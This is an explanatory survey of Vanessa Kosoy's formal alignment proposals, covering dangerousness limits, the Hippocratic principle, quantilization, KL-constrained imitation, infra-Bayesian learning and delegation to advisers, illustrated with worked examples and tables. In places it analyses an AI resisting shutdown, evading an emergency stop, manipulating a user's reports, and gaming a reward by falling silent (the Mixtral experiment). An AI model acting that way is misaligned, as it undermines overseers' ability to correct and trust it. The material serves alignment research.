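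Kosoy may well be right that an AI far above the dangerous zone would have a suitable prior. But an AI that becomes more capable gradually could still enter the zone on the way, unless its understanding of people improves before its power to act does. Its developers can influence which improves first, for instance by keeping it away from the machine until it asks about the lamp. However, they can't use a regret bound to decide when to give it access, because the second AI already has zero regret by its own prior.

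## The view that a separate limit on harm is needed

An AI with zero regret by its own prior can still ruin a user whom the prior leaves out, as the AI with the warning lamp did. Kosoy responds by splitting the definition of alignment into two conditions that must hold at the same time. The first is a regret bound, which would show that the AI is useful, and the second would show that it is safe.

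The second condition covers every world that meets the basic assumptions built into the AI's prior, even if none of the AI's hypotheses describes that world accurately. These assumptions include that the baseline policy is fairly safe, that most questions are fairly safe to ask, and that the user's beliefs don't change too fast. No algorithm could do nearly as well as possible in all of these worlds, so Kosoy requires only that the AI doesn't fail catastrophically in any of them.

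### Dangerousness

To define a catastrophic failure, Kosoy picks an event S that the AI can observe, such as the end of the tenth step, and compares two policies:

- Follow the baseline policy until S happens, then switch to the subjectively optimal policy.
- Follow the AI's own policy until S happens, then make the same switch.

The S-dangerousness of the AI is the expected utility of the first policy minus that of the second. If it is zero or negative, running the AI until S leaves the user no worse off than not running it.

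In the lamp example, let the baseline be to take A at every step, for a reward of 0.6, while the AI always takes B. After S, both policies take B only when the lamp is off, which earns an average of 0.87 per step, or nothing if the AI has already caused the disaster. At γ = 0.99, this gives:

| When S happens | Baseline's earnings before S | AI's earnings before S | S-dangerousness |
|---|---|---|---|
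| After 1 step | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| After 10 steps | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.52 |
| After 30 steps | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.70 |
| Never | 0.600 | 0.074 | 0.53 |

Over the first ten steps, the AI and the baseline earn almost the same amount. But by then there is a 65% chance that the AI has taken B with the lamp on, in which case the better policy comes too late. After S, the user can expect to earn another 0.79 if the baseline was running, but only 0.27 if the AI was.

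Kosoy includes S in the definition to protect opportunities that a better AI could use later. Suppose a different AI breaks B's machine on the first step, without losing any reward, and then takes A forever. It earns the same as the baseline, so a comparison that never switched policies would show no harm. With S after ten steps, the AI's dangerousness is 0.904 × (0.87 − 0.60) = 0.24, because the better policy can no longer use the machine.

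Kosoy wants the limit to hold for every S because one choice of S is not enough. For example, if S is the first time the lamp comes on, the AI that always takes B hands over just in time, and its dangerousness is −0.025.

Like regret, the definition of dangerousness extends to users whose beliefs and values change. Dangerousness equals the expected sum of the AI's Bellman errors before S, measured against the value of following the baseline until S. These errors can be negative, unlike those that make up regret, because the AI may act better than the baseline.

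An AI that never departs from the baseline has a dangerousness of zero for every S, so the limit is easy to meet if the AI doesn't have to be useful. The regret bound would show that the AI is useful. But separating the two allows developers to prove safety for AIs they don't fully understand. Kosoy suggests that such an AI could attach a formal certificate to each action, proving that the action is safe enough. People would then have to trust only the program that checks the certificates, which needs no AI, and not the systems that propose the actions or write the proofs. Developers would still have to keep the AI from escaping its official output channel.

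The baseline itself also has to be safe. Doing nothing is a safe baseline for an AI that answers questions, but not for one that is already steering a car.

### Checking the user's answers by sampling

Kosoy thinks, based on a statistical argument, that an AI could meet the limit without a correct prior. The user's beliefs amount to a mapping from questions to answers. If the AI draws questions at random from a fixed distribution and predicts the user's answers correctly, it learns that its model is accurate for that distribution, whatever it assumed beforehand. It can then take only actions that this evidence shows to be safe. If no model predicts the answers well, the AI may have no useful strategy, but it can always fall back on the baseline.

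For example, if a model answers 1,000 independently drawn questions correctly, we can be 95% confident that it would get less than 0.3% of such questions wrong. This bound holds for any user, including one to whom the AI's prior assigns zero probability.

In the lamp example, the AI could stop at random steps and ask whether taking B right then would be a disaster. Its hypotheses all predict that the user will say no, but the lamp is on at a tenth of these steps, and then the user says yes. The chance of asking 30 questions without discovering the error is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A yes would show the AI that its model was unreliable, which is enough reason to stay with A, even though the AI still wouldn't have a hypothesis about the lamp.

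Rarer dangers are harder to detect. If the lamp came on at one step in 100,000, a thousand questions would fail to reveal it 99% of the time. At γ = 0.99, missing it hardly matters, because the lamp will probably stay off during the steps that affect the AI's utility. At γ = 0.99999, always taking B would lose about half of the utility. An AI that plans further ahead therefore has to test its model on more questions before it can leave the baseline.

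Kosoy has also argued that the limit may be impossible to meet. If the dialogue scheme can't work unless the AI also argues against its own translations, the answer that matters is the one the user would keep after hearing any rebuttal. The AI can become confident about how the user will respond to a question, but in the worst case it can't become certain that no rebuttal would change the response, because it would have to rule out every possible one. Suppose the user says that B is safe, but would take this back on hearing that the lamp signals a fuel leak. That rebuttal is one of an astronomical number of possible sentences, so random sampling is very unlikely to find it.

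Counting only the user's present answers would make the limit achievable again. But the AI could then meet the limit while causing a disaster that one well-chosen sentence would have prevented. Kosoy treats feasibility as the main open question about dangerousness.

### Shutdown and false assumptions

Kosoy illustrates the limit with a user who tries to shut the AI down. The AI can comply, resist defensively by preventing the shutdown without doing irreversible damage, or resist offensively by doing something permanent to the user to end the attempts. The baseline is to comply, and the user's stated beliefs favor the shutdown.

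Suppose the user expects a reward of 0.7 per step once the AI is off and 0.4 per step while it resists. At γ = 0.999, resisting defensively for n steps lowers the user's expected utility by 0.3 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ), so a limit of 0.01 on dangerousness allows at most 33 steps of resistance. An offensive response that fixed the user's reward at 0.4 forever would lower it by 0.3, 30 times the limit. Kosoy concludes that an AI with low dangerousness might resist briefly but would then comply. Unlike a regret bound, the limit would give this protection even when the AI's prior leaves the user out.

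One reader thought the limit on dangerousness was close or even identical to attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an AI for changing how well it could pursue various other goals. Kosoy replied that attainable utility preservation is a specific change to a learning algorithm, while the limit is a requirement that any algorithm can meet or fail. Kosoy also sees the limit mainly as a way to ensure that running the AI is no worse than not running it, rather than as a way to make the AI corrigible.

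The limit on dangerousness is not guaranteed to hold in a world where the basic assumptions are false. Kosoy's dialogue scheme therefore includes an emergency stop, "Universe W", which shuts the AI down if the user would probably confirm that those assumptions are wrong. Suppose W starts with a probability of one in a million, and the AI shuts down when that probability reaches 1%. If each surprising pattern in the world is five times as likely under W as under the other hypotheses, six such patterns are enough to trigger the shutdown.

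An AI could evade this rule by deciding that nearly all possible futures are corrupt, since a "yes" from a manipulated user doesn't count. Kosoy prevents this by choosing a prior under which corrupt futures are also a reason for shutdown. It would be better still if the AI first undid everything it had done and then shut down, but it is difficult to specify what undoing means.

In the lamp example, W would probably not help. The user's answers about average rewards fit the AI's hypotheses perfectly, so nothing surprising happens until the AI takes B with the lamp on. For W to help, the user would have to object before that, or the AI would have to predict the objection, and its hypotheses give it no reason to predict one.

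### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021, Kosoy proposed a related condition called the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's beliefs, than if the user handled them alone. A user with such an AI can either run it or keep thinking about better designs, and the principle implies that running it is at least as good as continuing to think.

The formal version assumes that the user and the AI share one set of controls, and that the AI decides at each step which of them acts. Let h be a hypothesis about the world and the user, drawn from the AI's prior. Let T be any event that is certain to happen eventually, at which we measure the outcome. Write V(user, h, T) for the value the user would expect from then on, averaged over what could happen if the user had been in control until T, and V(AI, h, T) for the same quantity if the AI's policy had been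 running. The principle requires that, for every T,

E[max(0, V(user, h, T) − V(AI, h, T))] ≤ ε

Taking the maximum with 0 prevents gains under one hypothesis from offsetting harm under another. Suppose the AI improves matters by 0.1 under hypotheses with a total probability of 99%, and makes them worse by 0.5 under the rest. On a plain average, the user gains 0.094. With the maximum, the gains count as 0 and the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so this AI fails if ε is 0.001.

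But the average is over the AI's own prior, so the formula again assumes realizability. The AI in the lamp example satisfies it with ε = 0. Under every hypothesis that AI considers, B is the better action whether or not the lamp is on, so always taking B is at least as good as whatever the user would have done. If the prior gives the true hypothesis probability p, the harm under that hypothesis can be as large as ε/p, just as with regret. Dangerousness was supposed to avoid this dependence on the prior by covering every world that meets the basic assumptions.

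Kosoy uses the Hippocratic principle to clarify what corrigibility requires. People want an AI to accept corrections because they may have made mistakes in building it. But if a mistake can spoil the AI's goals, it could presumably spoil its willingness to accept corrections too. Kosoy answers that designers have to assume that some part of the AI is free of mistakes, and that corrigibility has a clear meaning only relative to that assumption. The Hippocratic principle assumes that the AI's information about its user is reliable, though it may be incomplete. The AI can then resist a modification only if it is highly confident that resisting is harmless, and with reliable information it shouldn't reach that conclusion when the modification is beneficial.

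### Improving on the user in short steps

An AI can satisfy the principle by letting the user make every decision. To show that an AI can satisfy it and still be useful, Kosoy described Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, a protocol based on quantilization. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilization for cases where a utility function leaves out something people care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

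A quantilizer ranks the actions that a baseline policy might take and picks one at random from the top fraction φ, in proportion to the baseline's probabilities. With φ = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as φ approaches 0 it comes to always take the highest-ranked action.

A quantilizer with fraction φ takes any action at most 1/φ times as often as the baseline does. If the baseline leads to some disaster with probability ε, then

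probability of disaster ≤ ε/φ

If a user would cause a disaster 1% of the time, an AI that quantilizes with φ = 1/5 would cause it at most 5% of the time. The bound holds even if the ranking puts the disaster first, as happens when the disaster corrupts the ranking.

In the protocol, the user works on a hard task, such as building a defense against malign AI, and regularly reports a timeline giving the probabilities of success and failure by each future date if the user continues alone. The AI learns to predict the user's actions and reports. At first it mostly lets the user act. Later it takes control for short periods, quantilizing over what the user might have done and ranking each option by the chance of success the user would report afterwards. The protocol counts an option as a failure if it would corrupt the report, for example by manipulating the user into false optimism.

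In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes considers a user who is 99% confident of not failing within the next hour. If the user is well calibrated about such dangers, their own policy leads to disaster in that hour at most 1% of the time. The AI draws five samples of what the user might do and takes the one it predicts will lead to the best report. The risk of disaster rises to at most 5%, but in the other 95% of cases the AI probably does much better than the user would have.

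Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on φ. Suppose 1% of the user's possible actions corrupt the report and so always rank highest. The other actions lead to honest reports, in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 30% and 50%.

| Fraction φ | Chance of corruption | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the user's own policy) | 1% | 40% |
| 1/5 | 5% | 46% |
| 1/10 | 10% | 44% |
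| 1/50 | 50% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 100% | 0% |

Mild selection helps the user, but selecting too hard is fatal. The AI can use the reported chance of failing soon to find a value of φ that is guaranteed to help on average.

The periods have to be short because the user may well expect to fail eventually. If there is a 20% chance of corruption over a year's work, quantilizing over the whole year with φ = 1/5 guarantees nothing, since ε/φ is 1. But the user rarely expects to fail within the hour. After an hour, the AI hands control back and the user reports again. The user is probably still uncorrupted, so an improved forecast is probably genuine, and the AI can repeat the process. However, the risks accumulate. Over twenty periods with a 5% risk each, the probability of corruption could reach 64%, so each period has to bring enough improvement to outweigh its risk.

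One objection is that repetition destroys the safety of quantilization. A single choice with φ = 1/5 makes any course of action at most five times as likely as under the user's policy, but ten choices can make a particular sequence up to 5¹⁰ times as likely, or almost ten million. An AI with a strange goal might reach it through many small steps that each looked like something a person would do. Kosoy replies that in each period the AI in this protocol optimizes only for the user's evaluation at the end of that period, and never ranks options by a long-term goal of its own. This answers the objection if the evaluations are sound, but it relies heavily on them.

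The protocol also limits what the AI can achieve. In chess, the AI would repeatedly steer toward positions that the user recognized as good but would have needed luck to reach. It would beat the user easily but lose to a program that simply played to win. Kosoy accepts that such an AI might be unable to compete with an unconstrained, unaligned one, but thinks it might still be good enough. Kosoy offers the protocol only as proof that the principle is achievable. The AI's actual instruction is to maximize the user's expected utility subject to the principle, and a better method might exist. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization from single choices to policies in environments with finitely many states, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding those policies.

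The protocol requires the AI to learn less than a subjective regret bound does. The AI has to predict the user's actions and reports, which it can check afterwards, rather than everything the user believes. Byrnes accepts that a system that predicted both accurately would be no more dangerous than a person working alone. His main doubt is whether anyone can safely build a predictor that good.

### Staying close to an imitation

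Quantilization compares the AI with the user's real policy, but in practice the AI has only a learned model of that policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an optimizer can exploit the difference between the two. The paper studies a common method for training language models, in which the AI earns rewards but has to stay close to a base model that imitates people.

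The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely a behavior is under the AI's policy than under the base model, averaged over the AI's own behavior. If the AI always follows a pattern that the base model would follow with probability one in 22,000, the divergence is ln(22,000), or about 10 nats. A limit on the divergence works well if the base model is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. Doing anything that person would never do would make the divergence infinite, so the AI can't do it.

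A Bayesian imitator is never that certain. Suppose it has watched a careful operator for years, and one of its hypotheses describes that operator correctly. Another hypothesis describes an operator who acts identically until 2030 and then does whatever earns the most reward. Observations made before 2030 can't distinguish the two hypotheses. If the second takes 200 more bits to describe, a prior that favors simplicity makes it 2²⁰⁰ times less probable, and that ratio stays the same until 2030.

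An AI that behaves like the twin therefore has a total KL divergence of at most about 200 × ln 2, or 139 nats. This bound doesn't grow with the number of actions, so over a million actions it averages about 0.00014 nats per action. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence limited mainly by the number of bits needed to describe the event and the utility function. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that they are no longer new, and the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

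They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. The AI played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a total budget of 20 nats, the AI learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The AI used most of the budget in the first few turns. Even with 10 nats, it often fell silent. Real teachers surely answer their students with repeated silence in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, so the AI's behavior had probably moved further from that of real people than its budget suggested. Another model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

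The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can easily make an imitator behave in simple ways that people wouldn't. It doesn't show a model seizing control of its reward, and the researchers consider the systems they tested too weak for that.

The result is a problem for trying to keep dangerousness low by staying near an imitation, not for dangerousness as a definition. If the twin's behavior after 2030 harmed the user, an AI that copied it would have high dangerousness. In Kosoy's protocol, the ε in ε/φ has to be the imitator's probability of disaster, which can be above zero even when the user's is zero. A tiny error stays tiny over a single period with φ = 1/5, but 87 such periods in a row, less than four days at an hour each, could multiply the probability of a pattern by more than 2²⁰⁰. The user's regular reports make this less likely, as long as the pattern doesn't also corrupt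 them. A baseline of doing nothing, or of handing control to the actual user, avoids the problem because it involves no imitation.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps all the hypotheses that are still reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each of them 0.5, the imitator uses 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person for help. In 2030, the operator and the twin would disagree completely, so the imitator would ask for help. As long as the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator.

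To be 99% sure of keeping the true demonstrator, the imitator must set its threshold for dropping hypotheses below 1% of the prior probability it gave that demonstrator. The lower that prior probability, the more rivals the imitator has to keep and the more often it may need help, although the chance of asking still falls to zero over time. If the prior probability was zero, no threshold is low enough. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and it can be only as safe as the person who answers its requests for help.

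## The view that hypotheses should describe the world only in part

A regret bound guarantees nothing when every hypothesis is false. One of Kosoy's remedies is a limit on dangerousness. The other keeps regret as the criterion but lets a hypothesis specify only a few properties of the world or the user, rather than the probability of every observation. Such a hypothesis is much more likely to be true.

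### Between realizable and agnostic learning

Kosoy proposes a "quasi-realizable" setting, between the realizable setting, where some hypothesis is exactly true, and the agnostic setting, where none has to be. In the quasi-realizable setting, the hypotheses may not include a perfect description of the environment, but at least one is a true, incomplete description.

Kosoy developed this idea because agnostic learning seemed to offer little to an agent whose actions affect what happens next: "I know of no agnostic result for reinforcement learning." Li's results show that this statement is now out of date. Li also notes that taking the best policy for each model turns any class of models into an equally large class of policies, but the reverse conversion isn't always possible.

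The practical complaint has held up better. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, conclude that agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an infeasible amount of data, and that theorists know good bounds only for very simple problems. Even with slot machines, regret can grow with the square root of the number of policies the agent competes with. If the regret bound is about √(nT) for n policies and T rounds, then with a million policies it is useless for the first million rounds.

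### Sets of probabilities and worst cases

For each action, an incomplete hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The environment may use any distribution in the set and switch between them at any time. An ordinary hypothesis is the special case in which every set has one member. Theorists assume the sets are convex, meaning they include every mixture of their members. This changes nothing important, because a mixture is never worse than the worst of its parts.

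Suppose an urn contains between 40% and 60% red balls, the rest are black, and a ticket pays 100 if the next ball is red. An agent that knows only this range can count on an expected payment of 40, and on the same from a ticket for black. No single probability gives both values, because a Bayesian's values for the two tickets always add up to 100. If each ticket costs 50, a Bayesian is always willing to buy at least one, while a cautious agent that values each at 40 can refuse both. Kosoy points out that a better-informed opponent who can predict a Bayesian could use its willingness to buy to make it lose bet after bet.

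Kosoy calls the theory of such agents infra-Bayesianism. It judges a policy by its worst case. If H is the set of environments that fit a hypothesis, then

Worst-case value of π = min over e in H of EU(π, e, γ)

Infra-Bayesian regret = (highest worst-case value of any policy) − (worst-case value of π)

The highest worst-case value is also called the maximin value. When the hypotheses are about a user, each member of H is a possible set b of beliefs and values, and we use EU(π, b, γ) instead.

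Infra-Bayesians imagine an opponent, called Murphy, who picks the worst environment the hypothesis allows. Murphy knows the agent's policy and may behave well for a while to teach the agent the wrong lesson. No real adversary has to exist, since Murphy only represents caution about whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

Theorists can often prove that an agent will reach the maximin value, which is a lower standard than the best result possible in the real environment. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret against the maximin value avoids this exponential growth. Several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once, such as "A pays at least 0.3" and "A pays at least 0.5". An agent with low regret under every hypothesis earns at least about 0.5 in this case, the highest maximin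 value among the true hypotheses.

Incomplete hypotheses also make the limit ε/p more useful. Infra-Bayesian regret is never negative, so the limit still holds, but p is now the probability that the AI's prior assigns to an incomplete hypothesis that is true of the user. A short hypothesis might have a probability of 1/1000 even if the prior assigns zero probability to a full description of the user. The user can then expect at least the maximin value minus ε/p.

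### The warning lamp with an incomplete hypothesis

The AI with the warning lamp ruined its user because all of its hypotheses were exact and false. Suppose it instead has one incomplete hypothesis, under which always taking A is worth 0.6 and any policy that uses B is worth somewhere between 0 and 0.9 in the long run. This hypothesis is true of the user, although it doesn't describe the lamp. Since a policy that uses B could be worth 0, the AI takes A at every step and gets 0.6.

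| What the AI assumes about B | Its policy | Maximin value | Expected utility for the user at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pays 0.81 on average and does no lasting harm | Always B | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Using B is worth between 0 and 0.9 in the long run | Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B safely pays 0.9 when the lamp is off; its effect is unknown on the 10% of steps when the lamp is on | B when the lamp is off, A when it is on | 0.87 | 0.87 |

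The AI in the second row scores 0.53 more than the one that trusted a false model. It scores 0.27 less than the best policy by the user's beliefs, so its subjective regret is 0.27. Its infra-Bayesian regret is 0, because that regret is measured against a different reference policy. A proof that infra-Bayesian regret is low therefore doesn't prove that subjective regret is low.

Learning that B gives an average reward of 0.81 per step wouldn't change this AI's choice, because B's lasting effects would still be unknown. The AI in the third row does as well as possible without knowing what B does when the lamp is on, since it only needs to know when B is safe. But its hypothesis has to mention the lamp, so someone or something still has to supply the right concept.

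### What theorists have proved

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves a regret bound for bandits with any number of actions. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day, and the residents of a neighborhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. The total number of trips has a fixed but unknown average, while the split between destinations depends on the weather, the films and even the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the split open.

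Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It finds the one with the highest maximin value and repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the outcomes allow it to narrow the set. Its total regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average regret per round.

The theorem requires hypotheses that restrict only the average outcome, belong to a family with a finite number of parameters, and take the form of linear equations. The agent must also be able to calculate its reward from the outcome, and the reward can't change too sharply as the outcome changes. The need for equations is a problem for the example of the AI with the lamp, because "between 0 and 0.9" is an inequality. Kosoy gives a family of examples, close to pure inequalities, in which the regret grows at least as fast as N raised to the power (D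 − 3)/(D − 1), where D is the number of dimensions of the action. At D = 21 this is N^0.9, and at that rate halving the average regret takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

Inequalities are less of a problem when there are only a few actions. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that any class of incomplete bandit hypotheses is learnable if the list of actions is finite. The agent can use the same method as for ordinary bandits, because Murphy can't keep the best action's average reward below its worst-case value for long.

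Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to problems in which one decision can be a whole policy for an episode. Their algorithm makes predictions using a kind of betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions stray outside what the hypothesis allows. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can therefore keep winning, so the predictions can't keep straying from a true hypothesis.

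For bandits like Kosoy's, this reduces the regret bound from about Z²√T to Z√T, where Z is the number of parameters in the family of hypotheses and T is the number of rounds. Ignoring other factors, a family with 1,000 parameters would need about 10¹⁴ rounds to bring the average regret below 0.1 under Kosoy's bound, and about 10⁸ under the newer one.

Appel and Kosoy also cover reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each. If the reward available in an episode is limited, regret grows roughly as H√(S³AT). With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound on average regret falls below 0.1 after about 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 states, this takes 50 trillion episodes. They do not claim that their algorithm is computationally efficient.

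Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a special case. The actions and outcomes are points in balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the action to the average outcome. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows roughly as √T. Kosoy and Pathak proved an earlier rate of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved.

Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list) or letting the actions form a general shape with flat faces. With either change, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find its best action unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

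These results are far from a proof about a user with complex beliefs. None of the theorems includes a user, and all assume that the agent can calculate its reward from what it observes, whereas an AI that serves a person would have to infer what outcomes are worth to them. The bandit problems also have no lasting states, and Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning problem starts again after each episode. Kosoy has proved that a class of incomplete hypotheses can be learnable without such restarts, but that result requires finitely many states and an agent that can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

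### How much the worst case guarantees

An incomplete hypothesis still has to be true. Suppose the AI with the lamp assumes that B gives an average reward between 0.7 and 0.9 at every step, whatever has happened before. This hypothesis gives a range instead of a single number, but the AI still takes B and ruins the user. A hypothesis that allows anything is certain to be true, but its maximin value is 0, so every policy has zero regret under it. Designers have to find a hypothesis between these extremes, and they can't use the regret bound to check whether it allows enough possibilities.

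Even when its hypothesis is true, an agent may waste any reward above what the hypothesis guarantees. Suppose an AI's only hypothesis is that action A gives a reward of at least 0.6 per step, when in fact it gives 0.9. The AI can spend a third of its steps on a useless action and still average 0.6, so it has no regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the problem with an agent that has learned not to touch a hot stove and expects the worst from everything else. If the sun comes out and the agent finds a coin, it may be far enough ahead of its worst case to touch the stove and still satisfy the regret bound.

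An ordinary regret bound allows a policy that takes a worse action forever if a light turns green exactly at the square-free numbers. If the agent doesn't care about the light itself, one hypothesis that leaves the light's behavior completely open is enough to rule this policy out, because Murphy, the adversary who chooses whatever a hypothesis leaves open, can produce the sequence that triggers the worse action.

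Suppose that the agent loses 5 points for each green light and 1 for each worse action. If the hypothesis doesn't specify the light's color, Murphy does the most harm by keeping it green, and the agent loses 5 points per step. The square-free sequence is green only 61% of the time, so the flawed policy loses 4.04 points per step on it, even with the worse action. The flawed policy therefore has no regret under this hypothesis.

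A second hypothesis, that the light is red at every multiple of 4 and every multiple of 9, is also true of the square-free sequence. Murphy can then turn the light green on at most two-thirds of steps, so a sensible agent loses 3.33 points per step. The flawed policy can still lose 4.04, which gives it a regret of 0.71 per step, so it fails the bound. The second hypothesis works because it accounts for most, though not all, of the red lights.

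Nobody knows how detailed the hypotheses would have to be in the real world. One suggestion is to add hypotheses under which everything the agent can't explain causes at most a certain average loss. The average has to be taken over some period. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of bad luck will eventually violate every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole future, the hypothesis changes with γ, but the definition of learnability requires hypotheses that stay the same as γ goes to 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees are "pretty weak", though better than those of the classical theory.

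Experiments also show that caution has a downside. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and gave it two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the first machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The agent learns which machine pays more often but assigns no probability to the world being risky.

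| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret here means how much worse an agent does than a policy that knows the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 99 times the Bayesian's, about what it would lose by choosing the worse machine 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret bound remains linear, so the guarantee on its average loss doesn't improve with time.

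### Permanent damage

Incomplete hypotheses don't solve the problem of traps. Every ordinary environment still counts as a hypothesis, one that leaves nothing open, so the AI still can't have low regret in both of the button worlds. We could combine the two worlds into a single hypothesis that leaves open which button is good. The AI can then guarantee an expected utility of 1/2 by tossing a coin, because Murphy knows its policy but not how the coin will land. Its regret is then 0, but only because regret is now measured against the 1/2 that a coin toss guarantees.

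The AI with the lamp faces the same difficulty if it can't ask the user anything and has two of the hypotheses in the table: that B is harmless and yields 0.81 on average, and that using B is worth anything from 0 to 0.9 in the long run. It can't tell which is true before it first takes B. Let w be the expected share of the total weight that remains when it first does so. If B is harmless, the AI loses at least 0.21 × (1 − w) by waiting. If B could do anything, in the worst case it ruins everything at once and the AI loses 0.6w. At least one of these losses is 0.155 or more, whatever w is and however far ahead the AI plans.

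The algorithms of Kosoy and of Kosoy and Pathak would be dangerous here. They are cautious about what each hypothesis leaves open, but when several hypotheses fit the data, they act on the most promising one. For the AI with the lamp, that is the hypothesis that B is harmless, which has a maximin value of 0.81 instead of 0.6. The AI would take B and receive a reward of 0.9 at every step until the lamp came on, after ten steps on average. The lamp would be its first evidence against the hypothesis, and the damage would already be permanent.

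## The view that a human adviser can prevent irreversible mistakes

The user could have shown the AI with the warning lamp that B was dangerous before it learned this from the disaster. People who can do a job safely know most of its traps, even if they couldn't write them all down, so an AI working beside them could learn about the traps from what they do. On this view, the AI's prior doesn't have to identify every trap, as long as the AI can consult an adviser while it works and can tell when it should.

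Several theorems make this view precise. They differ in how much the AI knows at the start and how much they require of the adviser.

### An adviser who never takes the fatal action

Kosoy's Delegative Reinforcement Learning gives the AI one extra action, delegating to an adviser. The adviser then chooses the action for that step, and the AI sees both the choice and its result. As far as Kosoy knew in 2019, nobody had proved a regret bound for an agent that can ask for help in a world with traps.

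The AI starts with a list of N equally probable hypotheses, one of which must be exactly true. Each hypothesis pairs the rules of an environment with finitely many states with a policy that the adviser might follow there. The AI also knows the reward for each state.

The adviser must be what Kosoy calls "sane". A sane adviser never takes an action that is a trap, and in every state takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some fixed number s. The adviser can otherwise perform quite badly, as long as the mistakes can be undone.

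A sane adviser makes the two-button problem solvable. Each button is fatal in one of the two worlds, but delegating has a regret of 0 in both, because the adviser presses A in X and B in Y. The AI can therefore avoid the fatal button without knowing which world it is in. This works only because the prior excludes an adviser who presses the wrong button. If the AI thought the adviser was equally likely to press either button in each world, delegating would be a gamble too, with a regret of 1/2.

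The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling, which is another name for Thompson sampling:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the AI samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, the AI checks it against every hypothesis it still holds. If the adviser might take the action under all of them, the AI takes it. If the adviser would never take it under one of them, the AI delegates.
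3. The AI updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, using the new state and, if it delegated, the adviser's choice.
4. The AI drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it drops the one it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates if there is none.

Without step 4, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the AI asking for help. The AI might drop the true hypothesis, but the chance of this is at most η(N − 1).

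Suppose an AI can press one of three buttons at each step. One gives a reward of 1, another gives 0.5, and the third permanently ends all reward. The AI doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. The adviser presses the best button 10% of the time and the mediocre one otherwise. At first, every button is fatal under some hypothesis, so the AI delegates to the adviser. After the adviser presses the mediocre button, the AI still doesn't know which of the other two is fatal, so it keeps delegating until the adviser presses the best button, which takes ten steps on average. From then on, the AI presses that button itself.

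| Discount factor γ | Regret if the AI always delegates | Regret with Kosoy's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.041 |
| 0.999 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| 0.9999 | 0.45 | 0.00045 |

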